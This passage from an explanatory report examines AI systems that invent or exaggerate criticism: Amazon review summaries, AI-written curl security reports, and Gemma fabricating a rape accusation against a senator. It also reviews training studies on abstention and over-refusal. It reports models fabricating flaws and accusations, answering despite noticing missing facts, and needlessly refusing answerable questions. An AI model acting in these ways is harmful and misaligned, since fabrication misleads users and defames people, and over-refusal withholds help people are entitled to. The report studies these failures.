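In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and sources, so they could change one thing at a time. Retailers, software projects and journalists also record what AI systems produce in ordinary use, where nobody controls the conditions. The value of these records depends on who counted the cases, how many outputs the cases came from, and what else could explain them.

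### Amazon's review summaries

In August 2023, Amazon began showing short AI summaries of customer reviews on its product pages. That December, Bloomberg compared dozens of them with the reviews and found that some exaggerated negative feedback. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* is a reprint of the story, which includes these counts:

| Product | Complaint | Customers who made it | Ratings | In the summary? |
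|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | Ease of use | 4 | Over 500 | Yes |
| Tennis balls | Smell | 7 | Over 4,300 | Yes |
| Mason jars | Rusting lids | 16 | Over 3,000 | Yes |
| Backpack | Cheap straps | Over 900 | 21,315 | No |

The board game averaged 4.7 stars, and fewer than 1% of its ratings came with criticism of its ease of use. Yet the remark that some customers had "mixed opinions on ease of use" took up about a third of the summary.

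None of this is stock criticism, because every complaint came from at least a few customers. Amazon's system made rare complaints sound common, like the assistant that attributed one reviewer's complaint about a stiff lid to "many users." It made the opposite error with the backpack, leaving out the straps even though they drew complaints at a higher rate than any other fault in the table.

The percentages probably make the exaggeration look somewhat worse than it was. Amazon lets customers leave a star rating without writing anything, so critical comments must make up a larger share of written reviews than of all ratings. Bloomberg also didn't publish how many of the dozens of summaries exaggerated a fault, and reporters tend to pick striking examples.

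Amazon replied that the summaries were helping customers find products and increasing sales, that it had heard "very few concerns," and that it would keep improving them. Higher sales don't establish accuracy, since a summary that hides a fault could also increase sales. One consultant described a client with 1,400 ratings of four or five stars whose summary mentioned "poor quality." But complaints from sellers are weak evidence too, because a seller whose summary is too flattering has no reason to complain.

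### How four complaints become a theme

Amazon's method probably explains the exaggeration. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes the method, based on a document by Amazon's engineers. One model extracts the keywords that reviewers mention most. Another labels each mention as positive or negative, and the system combines those labels into an overall verdict for each keyword. A small language model then writes a paragraph from the keywords and their verdicts.

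This resembles Wayfair's system. As a side effect, only customers who mention a keyword affect the verdict on it. If a kettle has 1,000 reviews and 20 mention the lid, half with praise and half with complaints, the verdict on the lid is mixed, although only 1% of reviewers complained about it. People also seldom write about a lid that works, so the verdicts on such details probably lean negative.

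That could explain the board game, if Amazon's system already worked this way in 2023. It explains the tennis balls less well, because seven complaints hardly make smell a common theme unless few buyers wrote anything or other buyers liked the smell.

Zhai and Ching were looking for a different distortion, caused by fake reviews. The fake reviews that sellers buy tend to be long and glowing and to praise the same general merits, so they are more likely than real ones to contain the extracted keywords. Zhai and Ching found that products likely to have fake reviews had more positive summaries than other products in the same search results, even after adjusting for star ratings and product category. The difference disappeared among expensive products, for which fake reviews cost more.

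They couldn't directly observe which current reviews were fake, so they relied on fakes that earlier studies had identified and on signs such as whether Amazon itself sold the product, which makes fakes unlikely. The result for expensive products makes other explanations less plausible but doesn't exclude them.

The two findings are compatible because a method that counts only the reviews containing certain keywords can exaggerate both a few complaints about a lid and a batch of paid praise. In both cases, the text is based on the reviews. Neither Bloomberg's examples nor Zhai and Ching's comparison isolates products that no reviewer criticized, so neither can show how often Amazon's system invents faults.

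### Security reports to curl

The longest public record of AI-written criticism comes from curl, free software for transferring data over the internet. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the project's security reports for years. Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, he writes in *The pressure*, so his team treats every report of a vulnerability (a fault that an attacker could exploit) as urgent.

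The team decides which reports are right, so it could be too strict, but outsiders can check much of its work. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains that since October 2026 the team has handled reports of minor vulnerabilities in public and invited anyone to dispute its verdicts. One reporter appealed a rejection to MITRE, which helps run the international catalog of vulnerabilities, and MITRE agreed with the team.

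From April 2019, the curl project paid for reports of real vulnerabilities. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). The team confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities (15%) and 92 as ordinary bugs (19%). Another 311 (65%) were neither. Most reports were therefore already wrong before AI made them easy to write. Some people ran an automatic scanner and forwarded the results, hoping for a reward.

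The share of reports that were confirmed then fell. Totals that Stenberg posted around April 2025 under his username, bagder, imply that only 5 of the next 43 reports (12%) were vulnerabilities. By early July, about 5% of that year's submissions had proved genuine, and about 20% were "AI slop," Stenberg's term for careless AI-written reports (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*).

Obvious slop can't account for the whole decline. If the team had thrown out that 20% unread, the confirmed rate would have risen only from 5% to about 6%. Stenberg (2025) notes in *A curl 2025 review* that reports not obviously made with AI also got much worse. He suspects that AI had misled many of those reporters too and that they hid their use of it better, but he has no way to measure this.

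Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, or roughly 1.5 to 12 hours in total. The team confirmed 5% of reports, so for every vulnerability it spent between 28 and 228 hours on 19 other reports. In 2024, by contrast, Stenberg wrote that the team could usually dismiss rubbish within minutes. A long, well-written report takes more time to disprove.

### Flaws that did not exist

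Some of these reports described errors that did not exist. In December 2023, a user reported a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times, found no such error, questioned the reporter and closed the case that afternoon.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts an example from a talk by Stenberg. A report from May 2025 described an attack on curl through HTTP/3, a newer web protocol. The report included output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program does as it runs. The debugger session was fake, and the function named in the report did not exist in curl.

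Stenberg's list of slop reports also offers a rough test of whether the invented faults are typical of the genre. In July 2025, nine of the 21 titles on the list alleged a buffer overflow or another misuse of memory, such as using memory after releasing it. Programs written in C, such as curl, are notorious for these errors. Of the 81 vulnerabilities that the team had confirmed in 2026 by November, a language with built-in memory protection would probably have prevented only 14.

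Memory errors made up 43% of the alleged flaws and 17% of the real ones. The genre prior explanation predicts this difference, because a model with no information about curl except that it is a C program would guess a memory error. The comparison is rough because the two lists cover different years, Stenberg chose the slop reports as illustrations, and some reporters may have asked their chatbot specifically for memory errors. Nobody knows how much of curl's code the models had received, either.

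### Real bugs with the wrong label

By the spring of 2026, the confirmed rate was back at 15% to 16%, the volume of reports was about double that of 2025, and "the slop situation is not a problem anymore," Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*. Almost every report now involved AI. The team confirmed one report out of seven, a similar rate, in each of the weeks covered by Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* and *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*.

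What remained was mostly exaggeration. Two scans with Anthropic's systems show how the team sorted the claims:

| | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | No fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The Mythos report called all five of its findings "confirmed." Three of them were limitations that curl's documentation already describes.

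OSS Scanner is a service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that one of its four groundless claims had the problem backward, so the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability the claim described.

Only 4 of the 45 claims in the November scan (9%) were false alarms, but in 40 (89%) something was wrongly labeled a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

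The scanner may have overreported vulnerabilities partly because the curl team had recently raised its requirements for calling something a minor vulnerability. The team might have accepted some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier. But the scanner could also report faults as ordinary bugs, and it listed another 23 findings that way.

Human experts with AI tools produced a similar mix. A security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. The team treated one as a vulnerability, and the rest were ordinary bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms, according to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

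The team can't safely ignore such reports. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner found one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. In rare conditions, it could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. In the kettle example, the assistant would now read the reviews correctly but call a stiff lid a safety hazard, and occasionally it would be right.

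### Why the junk went away

Stenberg ended the payments on January 31, 2026, and within three months the junk submissions had largely disappeared. Given the timing, the payments are an obvious possible cause. He had long suspected them, since rewards of up to $10,000 gave people a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced.

Several facts suggest that payment isn't the whole explanation. curl had paid rewards since 2019, years before the decline. Figures from HackerOne, which ran curl's program, show no comparable rise in reports at Ruby, Node and Rails, other open-source projects with paid programs. Someone at Stenberg's talk described a 600% increase at a project that had never paid. Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that slop kept arriving after the payments stopped. A month later he still thought it was too early to judge, writing in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*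 only that slop "may" have become rarer.

The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when the payments ended, then back to HackerOne on March 1. Stenberg dates the improvement from the return, so even the timing doesn't isolate the effect of ending the payments.

The project published nine vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and had confirmed 81 in 2026 by November. The departure of careless reporters can't explain that increase, though it may have raised the share of reports that were confirmed without any improvement in the models.

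Better models and better tools can explain that increase. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than twenty other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, said they had seen the same change at about the same time. The poll was informal, and those who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. Payments also changed elsewhere, because the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had financed curl's rewards, paused its payouts that spring.

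The effect of the models is harder to separate from that of the tools built around them. *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* reports that in December 2025, while curl still paid rewards, two of six reports in one week were clearly slop, yet AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Specialized analyzers from ZeroPath and Aisle led to several hundred bug fixes that year. People who ran these analyzers evidently got far better results than those who pasted code into a chatbot, though both groups had access to models of the same period.

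One difference is that newer reports often include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the alleged fault. Stenberg says writing one used to be a hard part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two." Running the reproducer tests the claim, much as Jin and Chen's filter did by running a model's proposed fix. A reporter who runs it before submitting will discard a claim about a buffer overflow that doesn't exist. The reproducer can't show whether a real bug is also a security risk, which would explain why invented flaws nearly vanished while exaggerated ones remained.

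Better models and tools are therefore the best explanation for the rise in real findings. Ending payments may have helped remove the junk, but it's impossible to tell from curl's record how much.

### An accusation nobody had made

Invented criticism does more harm when its subject is a person. In October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of small models that anyone can download. Someone had asked Gemma whether Blackburn had been accused of rape. By her account, it answered with a detailed story of misconduct during an election campaign and gave links to news articles. She wrote that no one had ever made such an accusation, that the campaign year was wrong, and that the links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

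Google replied publicly that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool or a source of factual answers. It removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers. The reply explains why Google hadn't prepared Gemma for such questions, but not why the model produced an accusation instead of answering that it had no information about one.

The question supplied no source, so the case resembles the experiments in which researchers withheld the evidence. Scandals are common in political news, and a model trained on such news might well supply one, consistent with the genre prior. The question may have hinted at an accusation without presupposing one, much as asking about a kettle's drawbacks hints that it has some. A small model may also have confused her with someone else.

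One published answer isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Researchers could ask Gemma the same question about a hundred politicians whom nobody has accused of such a crime, then ask neutrally what each is known for. If the accusations appeared only after the first question, its wording would be at least part of the cause.

### The answers that nobody records

Blackburn's letter doesn't show how often Gemma would have answered correctly, and curl's much longer record has a similar gap. The curl team knows how many reports it received, but not how many people asked a model to find a vulnerability and were told it found none. Suppose 1,000 people ask and the model invents a flaw for 2% of them. The team receives 20 false reports and never sees the 980 correct answers. If 10,000 people ask the following year, the team receives 200 false reports, even though the model hasn't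 changed.

The confirmed rate at curl therefore covers only the reports that people chose to send, so it can't be converted into a false-alarm rate for any model. The strength of curl's record is that one team judged similar claims for seven years, over several generations of models, and recorded the burden the errors caused. No laboratory experiment described here covers such a long period, and an account based only on the 2025 reports would have been out of date by spring 2026.

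The companies that run these systems could provide most of the missing evidence. HackerOne could estimate the effect of payment by comparing, month by month, projects that stopped paying for reports with projects that continued. Amazon could run the test suggested for Wayfair, counting how many summaries mention a fault when the reviews contain no complaints. It could also generate a second version of each summary, with an instruction to report only what reviewers said, as a control.

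## Training that rewards saying the source doesn't say

A shopper can tell a model to report only what is in the reviews, but the instruction works for one request at a time, and few shoppers would think to add it. Developers can instead try to train a model to answer "The reviews report no drawbacks" without a reminder. Whether this works depends on which answers the training rewards and which examples it includes.

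### Raters and reward models dislike doubt

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five openly available reward models, most of them among the best of their kind. Reward models score answers during training. The researchers gave each one the same answer in two forms, "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." A good reward model should score the plain form higher if X is right and the hedged form higher if X is wrong.

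All five reward models preferred an answer without the hedge to the same answer with it, even when the answer was wrong. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included the hedge.

The preference for plain statements over hedged ones probably comes from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Human raters in the underlying data also tended to reject hedged answers.

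These results don't prove that "The reviews report no drawbacks" would score badly, because that sentence contains no hedge. It is shorter than a full list, but the evidence on length is mixed. Fein and colleagues compared correct math solutions of about 170 words with padded versions of about 480. The oldest reward model scored the padded versions higher. Several newer ones scored them lower, because their developers had trained them not to favor long answers. None of these tests compared an honest "none reported" with a full list that includes an invented con.

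Written grading rules can also fail to distinguish an answer with invented details from an abstention. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an honesty scale from 1 to 5 on which a confident, entirely wrong answer gets 1, while "I don't know" and a confident answer with minor errors both get 3. A grader who considered the invented short cord a minor error would give the list a 3, the same score as an abstention.

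Some researchers now test whether reward models prefer a response that abstains when the source lacks the answer. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) includes questions of this kind. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applies the same test to legal questions, with scores adjusted for length because differences in the length of the refusals would otherwise have dominated the comparison.

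Fein and colleagues also reduced the bias in all five reward models by removing a direction in each model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from plain ones. The method didn't work well for sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy may be the more relevant bias here, because a shopper who asks for cons seems to expect some.

### What reasoning training did to abstention

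Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that models that write out their reasoning are worse at noticing missing information than models that don't. They collected over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises and questions that omit a necessary detail. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

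Researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training emphasizes. They often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, it solved more problems but abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable questions and less often on another.

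This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because developers trained both reasoning models on examples of written reasoning rather than by reinforcement learning. Better evidence comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences raised abstention for most kinds of question, but the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, lowered it.

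The exception was questions with a missing detail, for which abstention had already fallen sharply during the first stage, before any reward was used. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples included too few such questions. The 2021 review summarizer's training had a similar gap.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a small model with 88% accuracy labeled the answers. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) provide newer evidence from 27 models. They wrote 300 questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after the period covered by the models' documents, and 700 that the documents could answer. They could turn reasoning on and off in 13 of the models. Without documents, reasoning significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention in eight of the 13, by 14 percentage points on average, and raised it in none. With documents,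 the effect varied by model.

Most of the lost abstentions became *premise denials*. One model, when asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, answered that no such item existed, so it would provide zero points. The armor exists, but the model's documents were too old to mention it. An assistant makes the same mistake if it answers "The kettle has no drawbacks" because its source mentions none. When Thakur and colleagues counted premise denials as abstentions, their findings about reasoning changed. So a training method could reduce invented cons and still encourage the unsupported claim that there are none.

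Newer and larger models didn't abstain reliably more often. Giving a model relevant documents helped in 38 of 40 tests. Letting it search up to two more times significantly lowered abstention again in 30 of 40, with almost no gain in accuracy on the answerable questions.

### How large a penalty should be

Suppose that developers give a model +1 for each con that the reviews support, −*k* for each one they don't, and 0 for answering that the reviews report none. If the model puts the chance of support at *p*, listing the con earns on average

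*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 1, the model should list a con only if it is more than 50% sure that the reviews support it. With *k* = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with *k* = 9 it is 90%. Without a penalty, the threshold is zero and an invented con never loses, as in the zero-one grading of exam questions.

Even a tiny penalty should be enough to stop a model from inventing a complaint about a short cord. If none of the forty reviews it was given complains about the cord, the model should put the chance of support near zero. If it puts the chance at 2%, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to make leaving the complaint out the better choice. The size of the penalty matters more for remarks that the model can't confidently classify as complaints. Suppose a reviewer writes, "I need both hands for the lid," and the model assigns a 70% chance that this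 counts as a complaint. With *k* = 1 it should report the lid, but with *k* = 3 it should leave it out. If its estimate is accurate, leaving out such remarks will miss a real fault seven times out of ten.

All this assumes a grader who checks the reviews. Suppose instead that the grader catches only a share *c* of unsupported cons and gives the rest +1. Listing a con then pays if

*p* > 1 − 1 / (*c*(1 + *k*)),

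or for any *p* at all when the right-hand side is negative. The table shows how sure the model has to be.

| Unsupported cons that the grader catches | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With *k* = 3, a grader who catches a quarter of the inventions or fewer gives the model no reason to stop inventing. Raising the penalty helps, but it also punishes the model more when the grader wrongly rejects a supported con. If the grader rejects a share *f* of supported cons, reporting one earns 1 − *f*(1 + *k*) on average. With *k* = 9, this is negative when *f* is above 10%, and the model does best by never reporting a con.

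Training can therefore work only if the grader catches more than 1/(1 + *k*) of the invented cons and rejects less than 1/(1 + *k*) of the real ones. For *k* = 3, both limits are 25%. A grader who opens the reviews could easily meet both limits, but one who judges only whether the list sounds plausible could not, because an invented complaint about a short cord sounds as plausible as a real one about a stiff lid.

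### Changing only the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this arithmetic in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with retrieved documents, giving +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know." These rewards correspond to *k* = 1.

For each question, the model writes several answers, and training makes those with an above-average reward more probable. Suppose it writes two answers, one wrong and one "I don't know." If the reward only separates correct answers from everything else, both get −1 and the model learns nothing from the pair. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" gets a higher reward than the wrong answer, so the model learns to abstain. If the other answer is correct instead of wrong, "I don't know" gets a below-average reward and the model learns to answer.

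Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining. Adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice is best. Each version is therefore equivalent to some value of *k*.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Equivalent *k* | Certainty needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
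| −1 | 0 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results closely match the arithmetic. As the required certainty rises, the model gives fewer wrong answers and abstains more often. Going from *k* = 0 to *k* = 1 halved the wrong answers and lowered correct ones by 3.7 percentage points. Going from *k* = 1 to *k* = 3 removed more correct answers than wrong ones, as correct answers fell by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6.

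This is strong evidence that rewarding guesses can cause unsupported answers, because the model and the training questions stayed the same and only the reward changed. Naboulsi's study of invented citations had no such comparison. But the reward experiment used short factual questions and mainly measured whether answers were true, not whether the documents supported them.

Training models to abstain had different effects on their share of correct answers. On four sets of questions with documents, the three-way reward raised Llama's average share of correct answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%. For Qwen2.5 7B, wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, but correct answers also fell slightly, from 38.6% to 37.6%.

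The method failed with a bad grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on almost every question. Its published scores imply that it answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and almost none correctly. This was probably because the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. As the arithmetic above shows, that kind of grading error makes abstaining the best policy.

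Training on examples of abstention can also make a model abstain when it could have answered correctly. In one comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong in all 256 attempts. The model then declined 91.3% of a set of school mathematics problems and answered 2.4% correctly, down from 83.0% before fine-tuning. A model that learns "none reported" from kettle reviews might likewise miss real faults in code or essays.

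Wei and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 had done far better than o3 in OpenAI's own test with missing chart images, but the gap was much smaller on the four sets of factual questions, where GPT-5 gave wrong answers 28.3% of the time on average and o3 32.7%. Improvement on one kind of missing information is therefore weak evidence of improvement on another.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

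Rewarding a model for abstaining can teach it when to abstain only if it can tell that information is missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often recognize this, but that their answers don't reflect it.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models detect missing information separately from how often they abstain. The models were given questions that lacked a necessary fact. Leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of them, although they solved most of the complete questions. For two open models, a judge model then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the missing fact. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mentioned it in 45.3% of cases but abstained in 18.6%. When it mentioned the missing fact but didn't abstain, it typically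 assumed a value and carried on.

Their remedy, *Judge-Then-Solve*, requires the model to review the given information, check whether anything is missing and label the question answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it. If the model chooses "unanswerable," it has to stop and decline. The researchers taught this format with 1,091 examples, then trained the model with rewards for following the format and for acting on its own label.

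The main part of the reward depends on the question:

| | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information missing | +1 | – | 0 |
| Information complete | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The −1 is meant to discourage models from abstaining too often. A model that solves every complete question scores higher on average by declining only if it is more than 67% sure that information is missing. An unsupported answer carries no penalty, but the model forgoes the point it would have earned by abstaining.

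The next table shows the results for both models. "Noticed" and "abstained" refer to questions with missing information, and "over-abstained" to complete ones.

| | DeepSeek: noticed | Abstained | Over-abstained | Qwen3 30B: noticed | Abstained | Over-abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Instruction only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
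| Main reward only | 64.7% | 52.7% | 0.6% | 69.4% | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

(The paper's text gives 77.8% instead of 69.4% for Qwen3 with the main reward only.)

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the gap between noticing and abstaining. But it also lowered the share of correct answers on complete questions, from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3.

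Telling the model to check for missing information, without any training, worked about as well as training it with the main reward alone. For Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve raised abstention by only 6.6 percentage points over the instruction, and raised over-abstention by 4.1 points. Qwen3 noticed missing information no more often with Judge-Then-Solve than with the instruction, so its remaining errors are mostly failures to notice that information is missing.

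Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often information is missing. If it is missing in 50 of 1,000 questions, Judge-Then-Solve would, compared with the instruction, prevent about 18 of DeepSeek's unsupported answers and add about 68 needless refusals. Gu and colleagues argue that accepting more refusals can be right in medicine, where a made-up answer may do much more harm than a refusal. It would not be worthwhile for kettle reviews, unless reviews without complaints are common.

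*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a similar reward but splits the one point for abstaining in two. The model gets 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. If it can't give the explanation, declining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the model is more than 87% sure the question is unanswerable, assuming again that it solves every answerable one. This discourages an unexplained "I don't know." In the kettle example, a similar reward could favor "None of the forty reviewers mentions a fault" over "I can't tell."

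### Rewarding an early stop

Judge-Then-Solve ends the conversation when information is missing. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, instead trained models to ask for the missing fact and then finish the task. They took school mathematics problems, deleted a sentence with a number in it and checked that each problem had become unsolvable.

If the model tries to solve a problem with a sentence deleted, it gets no reward and a message that something is wrong. If it replies that the information is insufficient, it gets a reward and the deleted sentence, and can then earn a larger reward by solving the completed problem. The reward for noticing the gap halves with each turn the model wastes before pointing it out. Half the training problems are complete, and the model loses two points if it asks for more information on one of them, twice what it earns for a correct solution.

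Training by reward raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's rate of detecting missing numbers in problems from 4.6% to 90.8%. The rate was 45.7% with a prompt warning that information might be missing, and 64.6% with fine-tuning on examples. Reward training had no such advantage for the larger Qwen2.5 3B, which reached 88.0% with it and 90.3% with fine-tuning, though the reward-trained model solved more problems after receiving the missing number.

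Over-abstention, meaning requests for more information on problems that were already complete, stayed low. The published precision and recall on an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems imply that the rate rose from 2.2% to about 3.5% for the 1.5B model and fell from about 2.5% to 1.7% for the 3B model. Both models also improved at ordinary mathematics problems, which may just be because the training included many complete problems.

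These are very small models, and the missing item was always one sentence with a number. Qiu and colleagues did find gains on general-knowledge questions with deleted facts, so the habit isn't limited to mathematics. But the experiment differs from the shopper's request because there is always a missing fact to ask for. If forty customers had no complaints, the shopper has nothing more to provide, and an assistant that asked for the missing drawbacks would still be accepting the assumption that there are some.

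### Declining when the documents fall short

Trust-Align, from *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the task of reporting on a source. It trains a model to answer only from supplied documents, cite the document behind each statement and decline if the documents don't contain an answer.

The training data consist of 19,000 questions, each with documents, a preferred response and a rejected one. If the documents lack the answer, the preferred response is a statement that the model couldn't find one, and the rejected response is an attempt to answer anyway. In other pairs, the rejected response contains a wrong answer, a bad citation or a needless refusal. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

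The table shows how often two trained versions of Llama answered on three sets of questions. FRONT is a competing method that trains models to cite sources well.

| | Documents support an answer | FRONT answers | Trust-Align answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64% | 99% | 56% |
| QAMPARI | 30% | 100% | 22% |
| ELI5 | 21% | 100% | 16% |

FRONT's model almost always answered, whatever the documents contained. The Trust-Align model answered somewhat fewer questions than the documents supported, so it must have left some answerable questions unanswered on all three sets. Its citations were also better, scoring 88.3 out of 100 on ASQA compared with 66.1 for FRONT's.

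Similar totals can mask both refusals of answerable questions and answers to unanswerable ones. Song and colleagues report that a smaller Llama model trained with Trust-Align answered 89.0% of the answerable questions in ASQA, compared with 98.7% for FRONT. Given the total number of answers, this implies that the Trust-Align model still answered about 58% of the unanswerable questions, which is better than FRONT's roughly 89% but far from reliable.

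A version of the Llama model trained without any unanswerable questions answered every question on ASQA, even though the documents supported an answer to only 64% of them. When its training included unanswerable questions, the same model answered 56% of the ASQA questions. This is the most useful result for stock criticism because it shows that a model can learn to cite its sources carefully and still never learn to report that they contain no answer, if its training never includes such a case.

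### How to train a critic to report nothing

The experiments in this section used short factual questions or mathematics problems with a missing premise, where a program or a judge can compare an answer with a known solution. None of them trained a model to criticize anything. The closest case is OpenAI's CriticGPT, but most of its training examples contained a planted bug.

Training for the shopper's request would need many examples whose correct output is "No drawbacks reported." Researchers could pair each one with a nearly identical example that contains a complaint. One version of the forty reviews would leave out Reviewer 23's remark about the stiff lid, and the other would include it and have the correct output "One reviewer finds the lid stiff." Because the two versions differ by one sentence, the model could get full reward on both only by reading the reviews. Researchers should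 also include reviews that never contained a complaint, since deleting sentences may leave traces that a model can learn to recognize.

The grader would need to see the reviews. It could check that each drawback comes with a real quotation and use a judge model to decide whether the quotation expresses a complaint. It should also deduct points when the model reports no drawbacks but a reviewer mentioned one. Otherwise, the model could avoid losing points by reporting no drawbacks for every product.

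To see whether the training works, researchers would have to report both the false-alarm rate and the share of missed faults, and count answers such as "The kettle has no drawbacks" separately. They should compare the trained model with an untrained one given a clear instruction, because a clear instruction was enough to match plain reward training in Gu and colleagues' study. They should also test the trained model on papers, code and business plans, in case it has learned to call everything faultless.

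Such a study could also test whether models invent faults because they see too few complaint-free reviews in training or because the penalty for unsupported cons is too small. Even a simple right-or-wrong reward would favor "The reviews report no drawbacks" if the training included complaint-free reviews. Researchers could train two copies of a model on such reviews with that reward, adding an extra penalty for unsupported cons to the second. If both stopped inventing faults equally well, the main problem would have been a lack of examples. If only the second improved, the size of the penalty would matter too.
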